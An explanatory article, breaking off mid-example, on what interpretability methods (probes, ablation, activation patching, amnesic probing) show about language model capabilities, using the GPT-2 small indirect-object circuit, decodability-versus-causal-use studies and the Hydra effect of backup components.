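# What a mechanism found inside an AI model shows about what the model can do

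## What are a mechanism and a capability, and how is each tested?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network. Researchers try to work out which parts of a network carry which information, and what steps the network takes to turn an input into an output. Sometimes they find a part that performs a recognisable step of a task, such as detecting that a name has already occurred in a sentence. Such findings easily lead to claims about the whole model, namely that it can presumably do a task if it contains the machinery for it, and presumably cannot if that machinery is missing or an experimenter removes it.

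Researchers are most tempted to make that inference when behavioural tests can't settle what a model can do. A behavioural test can show that a model can do something, but a failure doesn't show that it can't, because a different prompt might have worked. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, therefore lists verifying the absence of a capability among the purposes for which researchers most need to look inside a model. Whether looking inside can settle such questions depends on what an experiment on a network's parts establishes, and on what it means for a model to be able to do something.

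### The parts of a transformer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a type of network introduced in 2017. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher the logit, the more likely the token is to come next. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities.

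As the transformer turns the text into scores, it keeps a long list of numbers for each position in the sequence. These lists make up the residual stream, and each layer updates them in turn. A layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes weights over the current position and the earlier ones, then brings a transformed version of the information at the positions with high weight to the current position. The head is said to "attend" to those positions. An MLP block transforms the information at one position at a time.

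Neither kind of component overwrites the stream. Each adds to it:

stream after a layer = stream before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

The final stream is therefore the sum of the initial encoding of the text and everything the components have added, and the model rescales this sum and computes the logits from it. This additive design lets researchers ask how much a single head contributed to the score of a single word. But later components take the stream as their input, so removing an early head takes its term out of the sum and also changes what those later components compute.

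A component is any part of a network that researchers can study or remove separately, such as an attention head, an MLP block or a single neuron. A representation is a pattern in the network's internal activity that carries information. A mechanism is a set of components and representations that together carry out a whole computation or one step of it. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that the researchers who found it say performs a given task.

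### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit in a language model is the one GPT-2 small uses for a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by present standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In a typical IOI prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the likely mistake is "John", the subject.

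Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher on 99.3% of the prompts.

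A simple procedure solves the task:

1. Find all the names in the sentence so far.
2. Discard any name that occurs twice.
3. Output the one that remains.

The circuit follows these steps fairly closely, with a type of attention head for each. Duplicate-token heads work at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write into the stream that a repetition has occurred, and where. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) work at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. They attend to the second "John", read the repetition signal, and write it in a form that makes other heads attend less to that name. Name-mover heads also work at the end of the prompt. They raise the score of whichever name in the sentence they attend to. Because of the inhibition, that is mostly "Mary".

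Wang and colleagues tested whether the name mover heads copy names by calculating what each head would output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in over 95% of samples, compared with under 20% for an average head.

The full circuit has 26 heads of seven types. Previous-token heads and induction heads deliver the repetition signal by a second route. Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to. One guess is that this hedges against confident mistakes. Backup name movers do little until an experimenter disables the regular name movers.

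### Testing a mechanism

The least invasive tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) illustrate probing with a classic test from child psychology. Maxi leaves his chocolate in the blue cupboard, and while he is away someone moves it to the green one. To test whether a language model distinguishes Maxi's belief from the facts, a researcher can train a probe on the activity in one layer to predict where Maxi thinks the chocolate is. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the information can be read from that layer. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn to work out the answer itself from other information in the layer.

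A probe does not change the network. Ablation removes the contribution of one component, such as a name-mover head, and leaves the rest running. The result depends a good deal on what the experimenter replaces that contribution with.

- Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. This is the obvious choice and often a poor one. Later components may rely on the head's average output as a kind of constant, so a zero can disturb them in ways that have nothing to do with names. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.
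- Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over a set of reference prompts. What varies between those prompts disappears, such as which name the head is copying. What they have in common stays, such as the fact that it is copying some name.
- Resample ablation substitutes the head's output on one other input, for example a sentence about Alice and Tom. The replacement is then a value that the network actually produces.

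The choice of reference prompts also matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar as the IOI prompts but with three unrelated names. Every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so averaging over those prompts would have preserved the fact that a name repeats, which is half the solution.

Activation patching uses the same kind of substitution to trace where information flows. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies the activity of some component from one run into the other, and compares the output with and without the copy:

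effect of a component = score on the original run − score on the patched run

Suppose researchers copy a component's activity from a run on a sentence with three random names into a run on the Mary and John prompt. A large drop in the logit difference means the component was carrying something the answer depended on. Wang and colleagues used a finer version, path patching, which alters only what a component sends along chosen routes. When they patched each head's direct route to the output, only a few heads in the last layers made a large difference, and three of these were the name movers. Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, copying activity from a run with the right answer into a run without it to see how much of the answer that activity can restore.

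From these interventions researchers derive scores for a whole circuit. Necessity is the damage that follows when they remove it. Barez and colleagues define it as the share of performance lost:

necessity = 1 − (performance with the circuit ablated ÷ performance of the intact model)

If ablating some set of heads reduced GPT-2 small's average logit difference from 3.56 to 0.89, the necessity of that set would be 0.75. To test sufficiency, the experimenter instead ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much performance remains. Faithfulness is the circuit's performance divided by the full model's, with 1 a perfect match. The IOI circuit's average logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, a faithfulness of 0.87.

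Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads to get that figure, so the "circuit alone" was 26 heads together with all twelve MLP blocks. The model could not do the task at all when every MLP block after the first was removed. The figure is also an average over prompts from the 15 templates, so the circuit may do worse than the model on some of them, and it does not measure performance on sentences of another form.

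Circuits are also scored on specificity, which is whether removing the circuit damages its task more than it damages others. Ablating enough of any network will ruin its performance on IOI, along with its grammar and everything else, so Barez and colleagues recommend comparing every ablation with the removal of a random set of components of the same size. They also report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour, a standard by which the IOI circuit is good.

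### What it takes to have a capability

According to Barez and colleagues, researchers who search for circuits define a capability as a dataset of prompts that exercise it, and count a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. This narrow definition is convenient and may be enough for comparing circuit-finding methods. But people who ask whether a model can add or deceive are asking about more than its performance on a particular dataset.

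In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) start from an old idea about human abilities, that a person can do something when they would succeed if they tried. On their account, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries" to. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method for picking words from the model's probabilities. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its architecture and its weights, the numbers fixed in training.

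Harding and Sharadin say a model is trying to do X when its being directed at X is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't imply that the model has a will. In the test they propose, the output should change when the experimenter changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the experimenter changes something that doesn't. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. If the prompt had begun with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the answer would still be correct, but it would stay 57 if 23 were replaced with 24. The model would be following the instruction, and its answer to the original sum would be correct only by coincidence.

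The same test is easy to apply to IOI. The answer should change to "Anna" if "Mary" is replaced with "Anna" throughout, but it should stay the same if the scene moves from the store to the park.

This condition matters because coincidental success is common in real evaluations. Harding and Sharadin cite work on BERT, an earlier language model, which scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using rules of thumb such as counting shared words. When researchers wrote examples on which those rules gave the wrong answer, its scores fell. GPT-4 had memorised much of a standard dataset of causes and effects, so its good scores on that dataset were weak evidence that it could reason about causes.

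"Reliably" means across a range of cases. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that picks every word at random. It would occasionally produce a correct sum or a passable poem, but nobody would say that it could add or write poetry. How reliable a model must be depends on the capability. For a harmful one, such as writing hate speech, even a single success may be too many. It also depends on what counts as success, which people tend to leave unstated. The 99.3% for GPT-2 small on IOI is the share of prompts on which "Mary" outscored "John". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later audit of the same model on the same task, puts its accuracy at about 80%. The gap could come from the choice of prompts or from the scoring rule, since requiring "Mary" to beat every other word in the vocabulary is stricter than requiring it to beat "John". The claim that GPT-2 small can do IOI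 is therefore incomplete without the prompts and the scoring rule.

The conditional analysis has a problem that bears on mechanisms. Harding and Sharadin hold that training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly leaves the ability in place and changes how often the model tries. If that training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try, "If it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, yet it seems odd to call the model capable of something it never does under any circumstances. They offer a fix from the literature on human abilities, which is to require that the attempt also be practically available. For a language model, that means reasonably probable. A mechanism that works perfectly but that no input ever engages might count as a capability under the original analysis, but it would not under the revised one.

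It is also unclear what "some set of background conditions" includes. A cleverer prompt is clearly allowed, but further training is not, because on this account new weights make a new model. Harding and Sharadin do accept that a model that needs only a little training to succeed probably had the ability before. Altering the activity inside a running model falls somewhere between prompting and training, because it leaves the weights unchanged but does something no user could do by typing a prompt. For comparing the evidence, the safest definition of a capability is reliable success at a task, across the range of inputs the task covers, under stated conditions that include any intervention.

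### Competence, performance and auxiliary factors

Harding and Sharadin's distinction between having an ability and showing it comes from linguistics. Noam Chomsky separated competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) redefine both terms without referring to knowledge, so that they apply to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the material and still perform badly because of anxiety.

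Millière and Rathkopf argue that people who study language models are quick to suspect that a good score came from a trick, but slow to ask whether a model that scored badly has the ability anyway. They call something that keeps an ability from showing in the score an "auxiliary factor", and they describe several kinds.

A test can add a demand to the task it is meant to measure. To find out whether a model is sensitive to grammar, a researcher can ask it which of two sentences is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences. The psychologists Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tried both and found that comparing probabilities often gave better results. Answering questions about grammar is an extra skill, which a model can lack even if it tracks grammar well enough.

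Another is a limit on computation. A transformer that has to answer at once can perform only a limited number of sequential steps, and the same model often succeeds when the prompt lets it write out intermediate steps first. Millière and Rathkopf give a cleaner example from an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as many times as the user chooses before it answers. In the test sentence, someone put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. With the same weights and the same question, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big after a few repetitions, and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

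Interference can also come from inside the model. Small networks that learn to add numbers as on a clock face can form a general method for the sums and still answer badly for a while, because answers they memorised earlier in training still affect their output.

Harding and Sharadin's conditional helps to sort these cases. Putting a few worked examples in a prompt mainly affects whether the model tries to do the task. They argue that letting the model write out its steps affects how likely it is to succeed once it tries.

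The linguist Roni Katzir, by contrast, attributes a language model's errors to its competence. His view has some merit, because a transformer does not get tired or distracted and computes the same scores whenever it is given the same text. A person who gets lost in a long sentence can usually understand it on a second reading, which is why we say their competence was intact all along. The glow-stick case is awkward for Katzir's position because extra computation there serves the same purpose as a second reading. His position is much stronger for errors that persist under every wording and with any amount of computation.

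Without some discipline, though, researchers can blame any failure on auxiliary factors. Millière and Rathkopf recount a dispute over letter puzzles, in which a model is shown ABC turning into ABE and has to change MNO in the same way. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that performance fell, and concluded that the models had no general grasp of analogy. Webb's group replied that the failure had nothing to do with analogy, because the shuffled version requires counting through an unfamiliar alphabet, which models of the time did badly. It is hard to tell from the scores alone who is right.

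Millière and Rathkopf propose a mechanistic criterion, by which a failure is auxiliary if its cause lies outside the parts and operations that explain the model's successes. Webb's group has a case if the parts that handle the analogy ran correctly on the shuffled puzzles and a separate counting step broke down, while Lewis and Mitchell have one if those same parts gave the wrong result. The argument over competence therefore depends on evidence from probes, ablation and patching, and is subject to the weaknesses of those methods. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can decode a feature or a circuit from a large network even when it contributes little to what the network does.

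### Six claims

van Duijn and colleagues sort the evidence about a model's abilities into three levels: what the model does, what information its activity encodes, and whether that information has a causal role. When behaviour holds up under changes to the test, and the relevant information is both present and in use, they see strong support for a capability. As a rule of thumb that seems right. But "in use" covers a good deal of ground, and discussions of mechanisms often run together six claims that need different evidence.

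1. The information is readable. A probe can recover it from the model's activity, for example that the second "John" in the prompt repeats an earlier name.

2. The model uses the information. Altering the representation alters the output in the way one would predict. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads with their output on sentences that pointed to a different position for the first "John", and the logit difference dropped sharply. Output from sentences with a different name in the same position had almost no effect. The model was using the location of the repetition, and hardly at all the name.

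3. A component is necessary. Ablating it damages performance on the task. The absence of damage is harder to interpret, since other components may step in, as the backup name movers do.

4. A circuit is sufficient on the tested inputs. With the rest of the model ablated, it reproduces the model's performance there. The 0.87 for the IOI circuit is a result of this kind, for one family of sentences and with the MLP blocks left running.

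5. The mechanism carries over to other inputs. Here the test has to be out of distribution, on inputs that differ systematically from those on which researchers found the mechanism, such as a story in which both names occur twice.

6. The model engages the mechanism unaided. It does so on ordinary inputs, with nobody patching its activity or training it further. GPT-2 small meets this condition on IOI prompts, because the circuit came to light in the course of the model's normal operation. A mechanism can also be dormant, with no effect on the output for any input that researchers have tried, though it would have one under other conditions. An experiment that switches on a dormant mechanism establishes what the model does with the experimenter's help.

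## If information can be read out of a model, does the model use it?

A probe's success at reading a fact out of a layer doesn't show that the model relies on that fact, for three reasons. The probe may have learned to do the task itself. It may be detecting a different property that correlates with the intended one. Or the layer may contain the information, but later layers don't use it.

Researchers developed checks for all of these problems around 2019 and 2020, and most checks used today are variants of those early ones.

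### What a probe's score depends on

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and with part-of-speech tagging, where every word in a sentence gets one of 45 labels such as "singular noun". They also gave the probe a control task, for which they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "dog" might get label 17 wherever it occurred. What ELMo encodes about grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

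selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activity, scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real labels, but the more powerful one does nearly as well on the random labels.

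*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is best solved by pure memorisation. The real label of "love" depends on whether it is a noun or a verb in the sentence, but its control label is always the same. Selectivity therefore measures how well a probe can memorise, which is only one of the things a probe might be doing by itself.

Researchers now tend to design the control around the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 real probes in the main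 analysis beat it.

The choice of baseline also matters. Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, trained a small model to follow chains of relations to one of 40 answers, and probed it on questions it could not yet answer. The probe found the future answer 5.6% of the time, more than double the 2.5% expected from blind guessing. Guessing based on how common each answer is succeeds 4.8% of the time, only 0.8 percentage points less than the probe.

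None of this rules out the possibility that the probe is detecting a correlated property. Most words belong to a single grammatical category, so a probe for category may only be detecting word identity. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) address this by running the probe in reverse. They predict the model's activity from a list of features, then drop one feature and measure how much worse the prediction gets. If dropping grammatical category but keeping word identity makes the prediction no worse, category adds nothing beyond word identity. The method helps to establish what a representation contains, but it doesn't intervene on the model, so it can't show what the model uses.

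### Information the task does not need

Even a well-controlled probe can find information that the model has no use for. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by deliberately making a property useless. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed them for the tense of the main verb. They trained some networks only on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help tell the pairs apart. For comparison, they trained others on the same number of ordinary pairs.

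The probes did about equally well on both kinds of network. For one architecture, they recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy from the networks whose task didn't require it and 82.9% from the others, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the ready-made word encodings the networks started with. When training began from random encodings instead, accuracy fell to around 63% for both, which was still above chance.

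Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this noise, which suggests that training rewards correct answers but doesn't push a network to discard irrelevant information when it has plenty of spare capacity, as large language models do.

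### Amnesic probing

If a model uses a property, taking the property away should hurt it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a procedure and applied it to BERT, which predicts words from the text on both sides of them:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, such as part of speech, from BERT's final-layer activity.
2. Remove from that activity the directions on which the probe relied.
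3. Train a new probe on what is left and remove its directions too. Repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Let BERT predict words from the remaining activity, and see how far its accuracy falls.

As a control, Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was high, about 94%, because the word to be predicted was visible in the input in this version of the test.

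| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT relies on part of speech. Phrase boundaries are almost as easy to read out of the model, but removing them did no harm. Across the six properties they tested, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much removing it harmed the model, although with so few properties they could have detected only a strong correlation.

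The method stops working for the sixth property, each word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence. Removing it took out 738 directions, nearly all of the directions in BERT's activity. Word prediction accuracy fell to 7%, but removing 738 random directions also lowered it to 12%, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether BERT uses this property.

The result for phrase boundaries is also limited. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing information about the boundaries lowered accuracy by about a point. They removed it at the last layer, so the experiment shows that BERT makes little or no use of the information from that point on. Earlier layers may already have used it, leaving behind a trace that has no further effect.

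### Readable but inert, and the reverse

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what can be read out of a single model and what that model uses. They studied a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the patches, and the model uses it to produce its answer. They trained the model to count up to ten black shapes, which it did perfectly.

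The researchers then ran the model on two images, one containing objects A and B and the other only A, and copied the activity at A's patch from the first run into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer for the second image from 1 to 2, even though A was in both images. Probes recovered the count only poorly from the object patches in those layers. In the last layers, probes recovered it from those patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activity didn't change the answer. Probes could also recover the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying that token's activity changed the answer only in the last layers.

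Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention in the middle layers is still carrying information from the object patches to the CLS token, so a change to a patch is carried along too, while a change to CLS is swamped by information that arrives later. By the last layers, on this account, the transfer has stopped, and the object patches hold a count that the model doesn't use. The experiments cover 20 pairs of simple images. In one test with three objects, copying one object's patch moved the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3, so the patches do not pass on a finished count. Still, a weak probe result appears to be poor evidence that a representation is unimportant.

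Bracket matching makes a cleaner test because researchers know what the model has to work out. In a string like ([{}]), each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on such strings. A probe could estimate how many brackets were open at each point, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions. Removing that information did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link.

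Sharma and colleagues intervened on the inputs that the second layer uses to compute where to attend, and found that the same readable depth structure contributed there. The transformers therefore use depth information in this computation, even though they can do without it elsewhere.

A failed intervention doesn't settle whether the model uses the information, even when no other component has compensated for the change, because the experimenter may have intervened in the wrong place. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a small language model, OLMo-2-1B, predicting sequences generated by a random process with hidden states. A probe could recover the correct probabilities of the hidden states with high accuracy, but patching had no effect, even when it replaced the model's entire state at that point. This suggests that the state there doesn't matter to the output,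 but the model might still use those probabilities somewhere else.

Comparing interventions on different parts of the same state avoids some of this difficulty. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) divides the internal state into a part aligned with the model's own readout and the rest. In all ten conditions, replacing the aligned part changed answers about a speaker's emotion more often than a random replacement did. Information about emotion could also be read from the rest of the state, but it had only a limited influence on the answer.

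Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analyzed a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that expresses a model's activity as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned set. They ranked 16,384 features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

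Ablation supported this. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing a set that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing a random set flipped 1%.

The title suggests a stronger conclusion than the data allow. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18% of answers, so what the probe read did matter to the output in this case, as Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge. Their attempt to identify the responsible features from the probe's weights alone failed. When they also took into account how strongly each feature was active, 16 features were enough to flip 17.6% of answers. These results come from one layer of one model.

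### Available and used information

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, put a number on the difference between what a model's state contains and what reaches its answer. They use mutual information, written I, which is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let V be the correct answer, H the model's internal state at the point where it answers, and Y the answer it gives. Then:

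available information = I(V;H)

used information = I(V;Y)

routing efficiency = I(V;Y) ÷ I(V;H)

The model computes Y from H, so Y can't carry more information about V than H does. The ratio therefore lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the correct answers to a set of multiple-choice questions are equally often A, B, C and D. Identifying the correct one then takes 2 bits of information. If the model's internal state determines the correct answer, I(V;H) is 2 bits. If someone who sees only the model's answer still has 1.5 bits of uncertainty about the correct one, I(V;Y) is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 bits. The routing efficiency is then 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25.

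If the model's mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, 0.5 bits corresponds to an accuracy of about 65%, not 25%. "Used" here means only that the information shows up in the output. A model that always gave the letter after the correct one, B for A, C for B and so on, would get every question wrong but have a routing efficiency of 1, because its answers would still identify the correct ones.

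Nobody can measure I(V;H) directly in a large model, but a probe gives a lower bound on it, because the probe's guess, like the model's answer, is computed from H. If the probe's guesses carry more information about the correct answer than the model's answers do, the state must contain information that the model's answers lack. Karim and colleagues tested this by giving models prompts that set one key to "apple" and another to "banana", with filler text after each, and then asked for the first value. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, was right 20% of the time. On the trials where it chose the wrong word from a list of about 50, a linear probe on its last layer found the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% expected by chance.

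Such a gap doesn't show where the information gets lost. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give an example with two possible answers. The model always gives the first answer a score of 0. It gives the second a score of −2 when the first is correct and −1 when the second is correct. The first answer always has the higher score, so the model is wrong whenever the second is correct. But the correct answer can always be worked out from the second answer's score, so the information is lost only when the model picks the highest score.

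They looked for the same pattern in Pythia-1.4B, an open model with public snapshots from its training. On 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong, a decoder trained on its final internal state found the right answer 14% of the time, and a decoder trained on its scores for the candidate answers did so 18% of the time. This is a weak test, with only 20 training examples for each possible answer, but it gives no sign that the final state contained information missing from the scores.

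### Does a gap reveal a hidden ability?

Routing efficiency is defined using mutual information, which counts everything that anyone could work out from the model's state by any method. Low routing efficiency therefore doesn't show that a model knows the answer but doesn't give it. Suppose a prompt asks for the prime factors of a very large number, and the model's state preserves the number. The number determines its factors, so I(V;H) is as high as it can be, even if the model has no way of finding them.

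A linear probe makes the hidden-ability reading more plausible, because it is too simple to factor a number itself. If it recovers an answer that takes work to find, the model has probably done most of that work, though the probe's training also contributes something. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) sorted requests to a chatbot into eight classes according to the help they needed, such as looking something up, calculating, or changing something in an outside system. In four models, linear probes picked the right class for 92.5% to 94.8% of the test requests, while the models did substantially worse when asked to classify the same requests in words. However, the probes had learned from 1,600 labelled examples, and the models saw only four. Some of the labels also follow a convention that has to be learned. For example, "Find a hotel" counts as only looking something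 up, even if the user clearly means to book. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the probes had more examples to learn from.

A convincing case would need three results. First, the probe's reading would have to change between two prompts that differ in little besides the correct answer (a minimal pair). Second, disturbing the direction the probe reads would need to have effects that disturbing a random direction does not. Third, researchers would need to get the model to give the right answer from information it already has, without supplying that answer themselves. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) attempted most of this.

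One study used 80 questions about cause and effect whose premises contradict common sense, such as a story in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In eight models, a linear probe recovered the answer that the story supports at least 96.9% of the time, and it beat a control probe trained on shuffled labels by at least 30 points. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. Always answering "yes" would have scored 47.5%.

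Ding and Zhang compared pairs of questions that differed only in which event was the cause and which was the effect. In one model, removing the direction they had identified shrank the difference between its outputs on the two versions by 96%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. So the model does use the direction to tell such questions apart. Yet moving the activity along that direction changed the accuracy of its yes-or-no answers by at most 2.5 points. When they replaced the whole state at a late layer with one from a matched question that agreed with common sense, 57% of the wrong answers became right, far more than with a random state. But because the new state came from a different question, this result can't show that the model was able to use what it had already worked out about the original one.

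The most persuasive result came from changing the question format. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 26% of the questions correctly when it had to say yes or no, and 99% when it had to choose between two arrows, one in each direction. No one altered its internal activity, so this is ordinary behavioural evidence that the model can extract the causal direction from the story. The arrow question is slightly easier, though, because it leaves out the possibility that neither thing causes the other.

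The original gap may also be overstated. Ding and Zhang concede that the probe's labels are partly mixed up with the format of the question, and that a probe trained on one wording averages only 67% on others. They therefore base their claim about the probe on a stricter set of questions, which separates direct causes from common causes and mere correlation. In this best-controlled comparison, the probe and the yes-or-no answers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were both perfect, which supports the probe but shows no gap between the two.

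Interventions that restore the right answer need the same scrutiny. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Karim and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400 by restating the correct value closer to the question. Because the prompt supplied the value again, this shows that the model can report a nearby value, but not that it could have used what its state already held.

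Ravulapalli and Chadha came closer by letting the probe choose the answer. Where the probe and Pythia-1.4B disagreed, they steered the model by pushing its activity towards the probe's choice. This repaired 174 of 271 errors, while a random push of the same size repaired 21. The probe read its choice from the model's own state, so the experimenters did not supply the correct answer. But a push can work whether or not the model has the information. The model's output was easy to steer long before the probe could reliably identify the correct answer. At an early stage of training, pushing towards the probe's choice repaired only 56 of 298 errors, while pushing towards the correct answer, which the experimenters supplied, repaired 239.

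Even for the fully trained model, the repair doesn't show that Pythia normally uses the direction in which the experimenters pushed it. Pythia answered 32% of the 400 test questions correctly on its own, and 75% when a trained probe chose the answer and an experimenter's code acted on that choice.

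## Why can a model keep an ability after the mechanism behind it is removed?

Unlike a probe, ablation tests whether the model's output depends on a component. But it can miss a component's role, because removing that component may change nothing if another one can do the same job.

In a toy network, components A and B each detect the right answer. The answer's logit is 4 if at least one is active and 0 otherwise.

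| Components left in place | Logit of the right answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | 4 |
| B only | 4 |
| A only | 4 |
| Neither | 0 |

A and B each have a necessity of 1 − 4/4 = 0, but the pair has a necessity of 1 − 0/4 = 1. A researcher who ablates one component at a time and discards every component whose removal makes no difference will discard both, and what remains can't produce the answer. If the researcher makes each removal permanent before testing the next component, the result depends on the order, because whichever of A and B is tested second looks essential and the other looks useless.

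Testing every combination isn't practical in a real model. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

The numbers in the table would be the same whether A and B are both active all the time, with either one enough for the ability, or B is dormant until A is missing. Researchers disagree about whether language models contain dormant spares of this kind.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

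The first well-studied case came from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, the model kept most of its preference for that name because other heads, the backup name movers, copied it instead. The researchers suspected that the backups developed because of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each training step, so the network does better if other parts can take over.

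McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is the layer's own term in the sum that produces the answer's logit. The total effect is the change in that logit when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since replacing a layer's output may also disrupt later layers.

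This happened because later layers changed what they contributed. Ablating attention layer 18, for example, made attention layer 20 add much more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads in place of severed ones. Late MLP blocks, which lower the logit of the most likely word in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

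McGrath and colleagues use a pair of toy models to show how different the two changes are. Let one component contribute x = 4 and a later one contribute f:

output = x + f

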